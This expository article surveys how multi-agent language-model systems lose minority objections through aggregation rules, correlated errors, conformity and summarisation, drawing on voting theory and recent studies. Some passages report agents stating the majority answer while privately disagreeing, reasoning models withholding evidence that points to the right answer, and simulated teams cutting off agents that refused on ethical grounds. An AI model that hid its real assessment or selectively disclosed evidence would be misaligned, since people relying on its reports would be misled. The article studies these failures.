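# Dissent preservation in collective AI decisions: how objections are lost and how they can be kept

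## What does it mean for a collective decision to lose its dissent?

Dissent preservation is the practice of keeping minority positions in the output of a collective decision. Courts have long done this by letting judges who disagree with a ruling publish a dissenting opinion alongside it. Developers now often give one task to several language models and ask for a single answer, which usually names the winning option and leaves out the losing side's objections to it.

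In this field, an agent is a language model that acts or answers in a role, such as "security reviewer", often with tools and some memory of earlier steps. Several agents that interact in a shared environment form a multi-agent system. In multi-agent debate, a much-studied variety, two or more agents work on the same task and can argue against one another over several rounds. Deciding groups can also include people, so "participant" means either a human or an agent. Dissent is a position that differs from the collective decision, together with the reasons for it. An objection is one specific reason against a claim or an option.

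### How a group of agents arrives at one answer

Any such group needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual positions into one output. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies containing 151 distinct debate designs and asked who makes the final decision. In 52.3% of the designs the agents decide collectively. In 39.1% a judge does, meaning a designated agent that reviews the debate and issues the verdict. Another 4.0% try for a collective answer and call in a judge if there is a tie or no agreement, and the remainder use other arrangements, such as leaving the choice to a human user. Only 97 of the designs spell out a method for getting from the debate to the answer:

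| Method | Share of the 97 designs | How it produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% | The answer with the most votes wins |
| Consensus | 20.6% | Agents talk until they agree, usually within a maximum number of rounds |
| Argument evaluation | 13.4% | A judge assesses the arguments and writes the verdict |
| Scoring | 10.3% | Agents score or rank the answers, and the best overall result wins |
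| Weighted vote | 5.2% | Some votes count for more, for instance those of more confident agents |
| Average | 4.1% | The system takes the mean of numerical answers |

"Consensus" can mean less than full agreement. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) tests three thresholds for it: more than half the agents, more than 66%, and all of them. It also tests voting rules whose ballots carry more information, including one that lets each agent divide up to 25 points among the options, but the system still announces only one winner.

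These percentages describe research designs found by July 2025, all of them debates without human participants, so they are a poor guide to what companies run today. An older review, *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024), examined 52 systems and found that the most common arrangement gave the final say to one agent, called something like "leader", "planner" or "critic". Most of the others used plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. The review included all sorts of collaboration frameworks, such as simulated software companies with a boss, which probably explains why single deciders were so much more common there than in a survey limited to debates.

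### Five agents and one objection

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) describes a company that asks five agents whether a proposed system architecture meets its compliance requirements. In the original case, the compliance officer leans against approval, but in a simplified version, every agent approves except the security reviewer. The security reviewer objects that nothing in the file shows that the system encrypts stored data, and the output still reads "approved".

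The objection is modest, since the reviewer does not claim that the data are unencrypted, and one configuration document might settle the matter. But an engineer who takes over the system a year later sees the word "approved" and has no reason to look for that document.

A different aggregation rule would probably also have produced "approved". A majority vote approves by four to one. A weighted vote approves too, unless the reviewer's vote outweighs the other four together. In Kang and Diponegoro's example, the reviewer's position is −0.8 on a scale where negative values mean opposition. If the other four each stand at +0.5, the mean is +0.24, so averaging also approves. A consensus rule that needs only a majority is satisfied at once, while one that needs unanimity keeps the discussion going until the reviewer gives way, the others change their minds, or the rounds run out. A judge might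 side with the reviewer after reading the arguments, but otherwise it would also write "approved".

Kang and Diponegoro define dissent preservation as the requirement that minority positions be "retained in decision outputs, not silently dropped". They list it among six things a protocol for governing groups of agents should provide, and find it in none of the five existing protocols they examine.

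A related and in some ways stricter idea is recoverable disagreement, which is disagreement that a later reader can reconstruct from the output or its record, including who objected, to what, and why. If the company's output says "approved, 4–1", a reader can see that there was a minority position but can't tell what the objection was. If the output says only "approved" but links to a complete transcript, the disagreement is missing from the output itself, but a reader patient enough to find one remark about storage in a long discussion can still recover it.

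At least one commercial product works roughly this way. Microsoft (2026) announced a mode for its Researcher assistant that gives the same question to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. Each writes a full report, and a judge model then summarises where the reports agree and diverge. According to Microsoft's instructions for users, both original reports stay available, so a reader who doubts the summary can check it. The product's task is easier than the compliance panel's, though, because the user chooses between the reports.

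### The count, the name and the reason

"Keeping the dissent" can mean keeping the vote count (four to one), the dissenter's identity (the security reviewer) or the reason for the objection (no evidence of encryption at rest). Systems often keep one of these without the others. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) makes this separation explicit in a model where agents decide whether to keep or remove a piece of online content. Each agent outputs a reasoning trace, a decision, a profile of its values or perspective, and a confidence score, but a simple majority vote uses only the decision.

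The vote count is easy to record and worth keeping. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge whether 600 pieces of code were correct, without seeing one another's verdicts. Where the panel split four to three, the majority was right 65.3% of the time, against 85.5% on the rest. A reader with time to recheck only some of the decisions should therefore start with the close ones, although the count doesn't show what to check in them.

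Knowing who raised an objection helps the reader judge how much weight it deserves. A doubt about encryption means more coming from the security reviewer than from an agent in charge of the budget. But names can also mislead. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, gave a deciding model notes from a group discussion, with each fact tagged with the agents who held it. The model gave extra weight to facts with many names, even though they had more names only because the experimenters had given them to more agents. When each fact that mattered was held by only one agent, removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. With human participants, withholding names can also protect the dissenter. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a chat assistant to which a junior member can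 privately send a dissenting view. The assistant rewords the view and presents it as one of its own ideas, so the group hears the reason without learning who gave it.

Of the three, only the reason gives a later reader something to verify. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a design for deliberation between agents and a human decision-maker, builds its minority reports from objections that are still open or that the group has knowingly accepted as remaining risks. Each report includes the evidence and the condition under which the objection would change the recommendation. For the compliance panel, that condition might be an audit that finds unencrypted storage. Argumentation frameworks go further and store the objection as an attack on the claim it disputes.

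Some objections have no such test. Two people can agree on how much water a data centre will use and still disagree about whether the town should accept it. *EJAI* (2026), a system for public disputes over data centres, treats disagreement over values as part of the record. It gives two simulated perspectives the same evidence, has the second respond to the first, and lays out the exchange in a table for the public to judge.

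### Three points of loss

The security reviewer's objection can disappear before the vote, in the vote or in the summary. Each case needs a different fix, even though the output is "approved" in all three.

An objection can be lost before the vote if the reviewer never states it. The reviewer sees four approvals and answers "approve", and the tally becomes five to nil. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, test for this by asking each agent the same question twice in every round, once for the group and once in a separate query where the agent is told that nobody will see its answer. An agent whose private answer differed from the visible majority often states the majority's answer in the next round, sometimes without changing its private answer. The more often agents withhold their disagreement, the less the group gains from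 discussion.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) looks inside the models and finds that agents that yield to a majority still represent the intermediate fact that leads to their original answer, even while giving the majority's answer. This suggests, but does not prove, that the agent "believes" its first answer, and the experiments indicate that a model can work out the fact afresh from the question.

Peer pressure explains only part of the loss of dissent. After one round of debate in Shu's experiment, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% on the 291 pieces of code that the panel could judge in every round, while accuracy changed by less than one point. But when the judges took a second look without seeing anyone else's verdict, unanimity still rose by about four-fifths as much. An objector can also drop out of the conversation. UA.News' *Anthropic study flags ethical risks of AI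 agent teams* relays a CNBC account of simulated organisations in which some agents refused to help on ethical grounds, and the others could stop sending them messages and carry on.

In the vote, the reviewer objects, but the aggregation rule discards the objection. How often the discarded objection is correct depends on the task. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that across six benchmarks, 39.1% of debates ended in a two-to-one split, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those. Together, these figures imply that on about one question in ten, one agent had the right answer but the group gave the wrong one.

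A judge or coordinator model could mention the losing view, but its instructions often leave no room for it. In *Learning What to Retain* (2026), the model that writes the final answer must weigh the other agents' work and commit to the most reliable answer. For one set of mathematics problems, the last line must be "The answer is" followed by a number. This is reasonable on a mathematics benchmark, where a program has to grade the result, but the same practice does more damage in a compliance decision. The prompts in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) ask a representative agent for "a single, coherent conclusion", and some of the prompts for choosing an answer also tell the agent not to explain its reason, which leaves no reason to preserve.

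An objection can also survive the discussion and the vote but be left out by whoever summarizes the proceedings. "The panel reviewed security and approved the architecture" is true but omits the objection about encryption. Imel and colleagues give a comparable case from procurement, in which a supplier has a spotless record on electrical safety checks but took nine days to respond to emergency repairs. A summary that includes only the safety record is accurate but may still change the decision. In public consultations, the omissions seem to fall consistently on minority perspectives. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which model-written summaries systematically under-represented them.

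A summary can also come before the decision. Motger and colleagues found a summariser agent in 21.9% of debate designs, and in some designs the judge reads only the summary. If that summary omits an objection, neither the judge nor later readers will see it.

If an objection was lost only in the final summary, keeping the original statements is enough to make it recoverable. An objection lost in a vote can also be recovered if the agents gave reasons and somebody stored them. No form of record-keeping can recover an objection that the reviewer never raised, and this may be the more common problem. When Imel and colleagues let agents discuss freely instead of scripting them to state every fact, a deciding model with the full transcript did worse than one with no notes. Most of the useful evidence had been lost before anyone summarised the discussion.

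### Keeping dissent, encouraging it and letting it win

Researchers use similar words for different aims. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 simulated policy deliberations to address "artificial consensus", the tendency of agents to settle on the same option whatever values the designer has assigned them. One of the remedies is to build the agents from different underlying models. This produces useful disagreement, but the final document may still omit it. The chat assistant for junior members also encourages dissent, by generating its own counterarguments, but a group could hear every one of them and still record only its decision.

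Letting dissent win is different from preserving it. When *Minority Sentinel*, a program that decides when to overturn a majority, does so, the output is still a single answer, and it now leaves out the majority's view. Agents can also defer too much to a lone voice. *DiscernBench* (2026) tests whether agents in institutional settings choose correctly between cooperating, refusing and escalating a request. Several models gave disproportionate weight to a single specialist who recommended escalation, and deliberation among specialists often pushed decisions towards escalating without making them consistently better.

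The presence of a dissenter is weak evidence that the majority is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) compares the chance of visible disagreement with the reliability of the group, assuming independent advisers of equal accuracy. If five advisers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they all agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. At least one dissents on the other 41% of questions, but the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of all questions. With twenty such advisers, dissent appears on about 88% of questions. Real agents tend to share their mistakes, so their figures will differ.

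A system can therefore keep an objection without acting on it. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) builds a procedure on the principle "do not force minds to agree; force the process to close fairly". Each session ends with a chosen option, the objections that remain, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision. For the five agents, the record could be as short as "Approved, four to one. The security reviewer found no evidence of encryption at rest. Reopen if an audit finds unencrypted storage."

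## What does an aggregation rule discard?

An aggregation rule takes a profile, the full list of who voted for what, and returns one output. Many profiles lead to the same output, so nobody can work out the profile from the output alone. Five agents who each vote yes or no can produce 2⁵ = 32 profiles, and a majority approves in 16 of them (one with five approvals, five with four and ten with three). A reader who sees only "approved" can't tell which of the 16 occurred. A tally of 4–1 in favour narrows the list to five, one for each possible dissenter, and identifying the dissenter as the security reviewer narrows it to one. But even the complete profile leaves out the reasons for the votes. A security reviewer who voted no after finding no evidence of encryption would produce the same profile as one who voted no after misreading the file.

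Rules for combining numerical answers can also discard extreme estimates or hide how widely the estimates varied. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) describe Francis Galton's 1907 report on an agricultural fair where about 800 people estimated the weight of an ox. The median estimate was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If a few people had guessed a million pounds, the median would have stayed the same. This robustness is a good reason to use a median, but it also means that an extreme estimate leaves no trace in the output, even if it came from the only person who had seen the ox weighed. An extreme estimate does change an average, but a reader can't tell from the average whether the estimates were close together or far apart.

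### When the tally is enough

Some of this loss is harmless. The classic argument for trusting a bare majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out its assumptions. There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and every voter picks one. All voters have the same probability p of picking the correct option, and p is above one half. Finally, the voters are independent, so that once the correct answer is fixed, one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

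P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. This probability rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, one voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 78.4%, a majority of five 83.7% and a majority of eleven 92.2%.

Under the same assumptions, a reader who knows the tally needs nothing else from the votes. Suppose that a agents approve and b agents object. If approval is correct, the probability of that exact profile is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, and if approval is wrong it is (1 − p)ᵃpᵇ. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))ᵃ⁻ᵇ. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, this ratio is the odds that approval is correct, and its logarithm, the log-odds, is

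(a − b) × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The names and the size of the panel have dropped out, leaving only the margin a − b. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

If each agent is right with probability p = 0.7, the majority in a 3–2 vote is 70% likely to be right, the same as one agent alone, because two votes on each side cancel. The figure rises to 93% for a 4–1 vote and 99% for a 5–0 vote. All three results appear as "approved", so a reader who sees only that word has only the overall figure of 84% to go on. Larger panels show the same effect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* gives the example of a panel of 14 with p = 0.7, whose majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

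In this idealised setting, then, the tally is complete. It is incomplete if the agents differ in accuracy, because each vote then has its own weight, ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). Suppose the security reviewer is right about encryption 95% of the time and the other four agents 60%. If the four outvote the reviewer to approve, approval has a 21% chance of being correct, and a reader can work this out only from a record that names the dissenter. The margin is also not enough if nobody knows p. A vote of 51–50 has the same margin as 3–2, but it suggests that the voters are barely better than coin tosses. The theorem has no place for reasons, since a vote is the only evidence that a voter produces.

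### Shared errors

Language models badly violate the independence assumption. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average across 71 models on one leaderboard was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three wrong options. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes.

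Researchers often express the damage from correlated errors as an effective number of votes. If the errors of n voters have an average pairwise correlation r, the panel holds about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The formula can never exceed 1/r, so adding more models like these would keep the total below 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent voters who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

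Better models don't obviously help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. Copies of a single model do about as poorly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts ten agents running the same model at 1.4 independent forecasters. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models emulate individual voters, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters.

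An effective number of votes is not a probability that the majority is right, as Hossain and colleagues themselves warn. To get one, we need a model of how the errors come to coincide. Karge uses an old one in which each agent copies a non-voting "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader and the agents all have accuracy p, the correlation between any two votes is π². Setting π = 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.36, slightly below Kohli's figure. For five agents with p = 0.7, the tallies then work out as follows:

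| Tally | How often, if independent | Majority right | How often, with correlation 0.36 | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 43% | 86.4% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% | 37% | 69.5% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% | 20% | 51.4% |
| Any | 100% | 83.7% | 100% | 73.1% |

A 3–2 vote is now right about half the time, and a 4–1 vote is about as reliable as a single agent. Enlarging the panel doesn't help. With this much copying, the majority of a very large panel always votes with the leader, so the panel's accuracy falls to the leader's 70%.

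The "leader" can be anything that pushes several agents the same way, such as a false claim in their training data or the evidence itself. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List argued that jurors normally see one shared body of evidence, so their votes are not independent given the truth. The five compliance agents all read one file. If it contains an outdated statement that the system encrypts its storage, a hundred more agents reading the same file won't catch the error. Dietrich and List show in their 2026 paper that larger groups can still do better under such conditions, but their reliability levels off below certainty.

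There is some dispute about what these correlations mean. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will look correlated even if nothing else connects them. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping the questions by how much human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. With finer grouping, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. I doubt the distinction matters much to someone reading a tally, though, since five wrong votes look the same whether the agents share a bias or the question was hard.

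Correlated votes can still be worth counting. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that all run on one model but receive different inputs, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of questions, though identifying that answer without the answer key is a separate problem.

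Hossain and colleagues also give a reason to keep more than the vote count. In their illustration, ten models vote 8–2, but three of the eight share a blind spot. Someone who knows about the blind spot can discount those three votes, but only with a record of how each model voted.

### How often a panel splits

The five advisers in the earlier example, each right 90% of the time, disagreed on 41% of questions. In general, the chance that n independent agents are not unanimous is

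1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which removes the case where all are right and the case where all are wrong. For five agents with p = 0.7 this is 1 − 0.168 − 0.002, or 83%. With p = 0.95 it is still 23%, although the majority is then right 99.9% of the time.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, from September 2026, counts a panel as visibly split only if each side has at least two votes. As the panel grows, the chance of a visible split and the chance of a correct majority both approach 1. Which does so faster depends on whether p, each adviser's chance of being right, is above or below 4/5. With n advisers, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pⁿ and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (4p(1 − p))ⁿᐟ², and these rates are equal when p = 4(1 − p). At p = 0.8 or above, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. A split first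 becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 14 advisers at p = 0.7 and with six at p = 0.6.

If a panel splits much less often than the calculation predicts for independent agents of the same accuracy, its members may be sharing errors. In the table above, correlation lowers the share of non-unanimous votes from 83% to 57%. Correlation also makes unanimous errors much more likely. In the paper's own simulations of 14 advisers with p = 0.7, independent advisers are all wrong about once in 20 million questions, compared with about once in 66 when the simulation's underlying variables have a correlation of 0.5. Easy questions and unequal advisers can also reduce disagreement, so a low split rate is only a hint of shared errors, and it can be measured only if the vote tallies are stored.

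### Three agents, two premises

So far each agent has answered one question. Real decisions often depend on several connected questions, and voting on them causes a different problem. Suppose a system complies with the rules if and only if it encrypts stored data and logs every access.

| | Encrypts data? | Logs access? | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
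| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a system complies only if it meets two requirements. Even if each agent's judgments are consistent, majorities can find that the system meets each requirement but doesn't comply. The group can vote on compliance directly and reject the system, or vote on each requirement, derive the conclusion from the results, and approve it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a paradox that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager had described in courts, where three judges decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it, which together determine whether the defendant is liable.

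"Rejected, 2–1" omits that the two opponents had different objections and that a majority disagreed with each objection. If the decision is instead derived from the premises, "Approved" omits that most of the panel thought the system broke the rules. List and Pettit give a more extreme example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They would do so only if three premises hold: the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three reject the plan. If they vote on the premises, however, each passes 2–1 and the plan is adopted. A record of the majority findings would not show that nobody wanted it.

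### What no rule can do

A cleverer rule can't remove the problem without giving up something else. Dietrich and List prove that no aggregation rule meets all six conditions below when the questions are connected so that some set of three or more judgments can't all be true together, although any smaller selection from the set can. "Encrypts", "logs" and "does not comply" form such a set.

| Condition | In plain words | A rule that breaks it |
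|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of individually consistent judgments | One that accepts only certain patterns of disagreement |
| Collective rationality | The group's judgments are consistent with one another | Majority vote on each question |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which agent holds which judgments | One agent decides everything |
| Pairwise neutrality | If two camps hold two rival sets of judgments, the same camp wins after they trade sets | Requiring unanimity for a "yes" |
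| Issuewise independence | The group's answer to a question depends only on the agents' answers to that question | Deriving the conclusion from votes on the premises |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If an agent switches to the group's own judgments, the result stays the same | Averaging |

If half the agents estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15. If an agent who estimated 10 then accepts the group's answer and changes its estimate to 15, the average rises above 15.

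Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the easiest to give up. But they also prove that any rule that accepts all profiles and breaks either condition lets some agent, in some situation, move the result toward its own judgment by misreporting that judgment. Under averaging, for instance, an agent who thinks the others' estimates are too low can exaggerate its own to raise the average. The stored profile might then misstate what the agents thought, which makes it a poorer record of dissent.

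The theorem is about consistency and doesn't prove that groups must lose their reasons. Its inputs are judgments without reasons attached, and a group can still publish every judgment and reason next to its decision. A consistent rule doesn't necessarily preserve dissent either. If one agent decides everything, the output is consistent but ignores everyone else. The theorem also doesn't apply to the five agents' single vote on approval.

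When a panel votes separately on the connected findings behind its decision, the majority's findings may not justify the majority's conclusion. A system that overrides one of the votes to restore consistency should record which one. Merging several agents' argument graphs into one involves similar choices. In a large group of independent agents who are each more likely right than wrong on every question, the inconsistency would almost never arise, because the majority would almost always be right about everything and the truth is consistent. This reasoning doesn't hold for agents that share errors.

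### Votes on training labels

Developers can also lose dissent before a model exists. They train and test many models on examples labelled by human annotators, such as online comments marked "toxic" or "acceptable". When annotators disagree, the standard practice is to take a majority vote and store only the winning label. A comment that three of five annotators find acceptable then gets the same label as one that all five find acceptable, and a model trained on these labels cannot learn that people disagreed about the first.

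In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. They argue that annotation practice treats disagreement as noise even where no single correct label exists. Common agreement statistics make this worse, in their view, because a project can raise its score by removing the annotators or labels that diverge, and the documentation seldom mentions annotators' dissent. One system in the review lets developers choose the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators. Changing the jury changed 14% of toxicity classifications, which is decent evidence that the choice of annotators matters. The stronger claim that majority labels typically reflect a Western, white, male perspective rests on two of the works they cite, not on a count across all 346 papers.

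Majority voting makes sense for correcting slips. If annotators occasionally click the wrong button, their errors are close to independent and Condorcet's reasoning applies. But a stored label looks the same whether the vote removed a slip or a considered judgment. Munir and colleagues describe alternatives that avoid this problem, such as storing the distribution of labels instead of the winner, or collecting the annotators' reasons and treating them as data.

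Some of the evidence on shared errors also depends on majority labels. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it didn't give the most common answer among 100 annotators, but on 821 of the 1,000 questions, more than 20 annotators didn't give that answer either. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible minority readings. This probably doesn't undermine the main finding, since the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a second benchmark with fixed answers. The dissent can be recovered in this case because the dataset's creators published all 100 labels for every question.

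## Why do objections disappear before any vote is taken?

An aggregation rule can discard objections that agents state, but some objections are lost before the vote because no agent states them. The security reviewer may notice that the file has no evidence of encryption and still side with the four colleagues who approve. Or the reviewer may never check for encryption, because storage seemed to be someone else's job.

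### The hidden profile task

Psychologists use the hidden profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, to study how groups lose information. Each member of a group knows some facts that everyone has and some that the others don't. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that members hold individually.

Mansuri and colleagues built a version for language models in which five agents choose between two job candidates. The better candidate is the one with more positive findings. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it counts four against three and picks the weaker one. Together, the agents hold eight findings for the weaker candidate and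 eleven for the stronger. Their first vote is unanimous and wrong, and no agent can tell from the findings it has that there is anything to object to. In other runs, up to three of the five agents have enough findings to get the answer right alone, so the group starts with some dissent.

In human groups, early disagreement helps with such tasks even when everyone is mistaken. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, 2006) gave 135 three-person groups a hiring case with four candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right candidate. Groups that began divided did significantly better, even if none of their members initially preferred the right candidate. A wrong objection can therefore be useful, presumably because people who disagree share more of what they know.

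### A threshold for withheld dissent

Agents that do start with the right answer may still not say so. Mansuri and colleagues propose a mathematical model of when a right minority can win over a wrong majority. There are two possible answers. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement. In every round, an agent looks at the statements of several others and notes which answer most of them give. Four numbers determine what happens next:

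| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c, the withholding rate | The chance that an agent states the majority's answer when its own belief differs |
| a, the internalization rate | The chance that an agent that has done this also adopts the answer as its belief |
| ρ, the reconsideration rate | The chance that an agent that states its own belief reconsiders it when everyone it sees disagrees (if only a quarter disagree, the chance is ρ/4) |
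| r | The chance that an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer |

When almost everyone is wrong, an agent that is right states the majority's answer with probability c, and then keeps its correct belief with probability 1 − a. Otherwise it states its own belief. In that case, since everyone it sees disagrees, it reconsiders with probability ρ, so it stays right with probability 1 − ρ(1 − r).

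Its statement also affects others. If each agent sees q statements, then on average q agents see this one, and for each of them it makes up 1/q of what they see. It therefore causes ρ reconsiderations in total, of which ρr end on the right answer. Adding these up, one right agent leads on average to

Λ = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r) + ρr) = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

right agents, where γ = ρ(2r − 1) is the net correction rate, which measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than away from it. The right minority grows if Λ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Setting Λ = 1 gives the critical withholding rate

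c* = γ/(γ + a).

With a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, the net correction rate is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The right answer spreads if agents withhold 40% of the time (Λ = 1.16) and disappears if they withhold 70% of the time (Λ = 0.83).

The threshold c* depends heavily on internalization, a. Halving a to 0.25 raises c* to 0.71, and setting a to 0 raises c* to 1, because agents that keep their beliefs can still voice them in a later round. If reconsidering is no better than a coin toss (r = 0.5), c* is zero, and a small minority that is right can't grow even if everyone speaks openly. The threshold also holds only if agents see at least three others, because an agent that sees only one treats that statement as the majority.

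When c is above c*, the group can settle on either answer, depending on the share of agents that start out right. If γ is positive, a group that already agrees on the right answer keeps it at any withholding rate. In this model, then, withholding does harm by keeping wrong majorities in place.

### Testing the threshold

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues compared each agent's private answer from one round with the visible majority in the next. They ran nine models in teams of four or five agents for three rounds. In each round, every agent published an answer and could disclose one private fact, but could not argue freely. The researchers told some teams to answer honestly and others to value cohesion, and gave the rest no guidance.

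On three of the four benchmarks, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their own threshold. The three were the hiring task, a hidden profile benchmark called HiddenBench, and MedEInst, a set of medical cases where one crucial finding overturns the obvious diagnosis. The result was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents combine facts from several documents. In every MuSiQue setting, agents who reconsidered moved away from the right answer more often than towards it, so the estimated threshold was zero and the model predicted no recovery from a wrong majority. The teams still gained a little from discussion. This may be because MuSiQue answers are free text, so the wrong answers differ from one another and a few right ones can win, or because documents stay visible once an agent has disclosed them.

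The second explanation points to a general weakness of the model, which tracks only whether statements are right and cannot represent evidence passing between agents. It ranks teams well but underestimates how often a team recovers from a wrong first majority. The link between dissent and reconsideration is also uncertain. In a test that shuffled the amount of dissent agents had faced, reconsideration rose in proportion to dissent in only a minority of settings.

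Correlations between withholding and gain could have other causes, so the researchers also set c directly in four models, after writing down their predictions. For c = 1, the software replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, and the gain from discussion almost vanished. For c = 0, it replaced every public answer with the agent's private one. This helped only gpt-4o-mini, the oldest of the four, because the other three (gpt-5.6-luna, ling-3.0-flash and gemini-3.8-flash) already gave the same answer in public and in private. These results are good evidence that withholding can remove nearly all the gain from discussion, but they also suggest that newer models lose most of their dissent in another way.

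Much of that loss seems to come from internalization. Models that reason before answering withheld objections less often, but their private answers tended to move to the majority along with their public ones. Switching reasoning off raised the net correction rate and the gain from discussion in all six models tested, but had no consistent effect on withholding. Reasoning models also tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts that pointed to the right one. As a result, gpt-4o-mini shared the decisive evidence more often than they did and gained more from discussion, although it used the evidence it had less well.

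### When a change of mind is justified

Some of the agents that appear to withhold objections have been persuaded. Mansuri and colleagues count every round in which an agent states the majority's answer when its previous private answer was different, even if new evidence changed its mind. In most of these rounds involving reasoning models, the disclosed evidence supported the majority's answer and the agent's new private answer matched it. These agents may have dropped their objections because the objections were wrong.

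*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents first answered multiple-choice questions alone. On questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning. With no information about the others, agents changed 37% of their answers. Shu's code judges had also moved towards agreement on a second look without seeing one another's verdicts.

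Of the answers that stayed the same without peers, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen. A further group held out against the bare answers but gave way to the reasoning:

| What the agent gave way to | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

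About a third of the switches were corrections, so persuasion explains part of the lost dissent. But almost as many agents gave up a right answer as a wrong one, and those that yielded only to reasoning gave up a right answer slightly more often than they found one. Agents showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When at least one peer was right, wrong agents switched to a right answer 33% of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong one 24% of the time, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. However, 49% of the wrong agents that held firm alone had no peer with the right answer.

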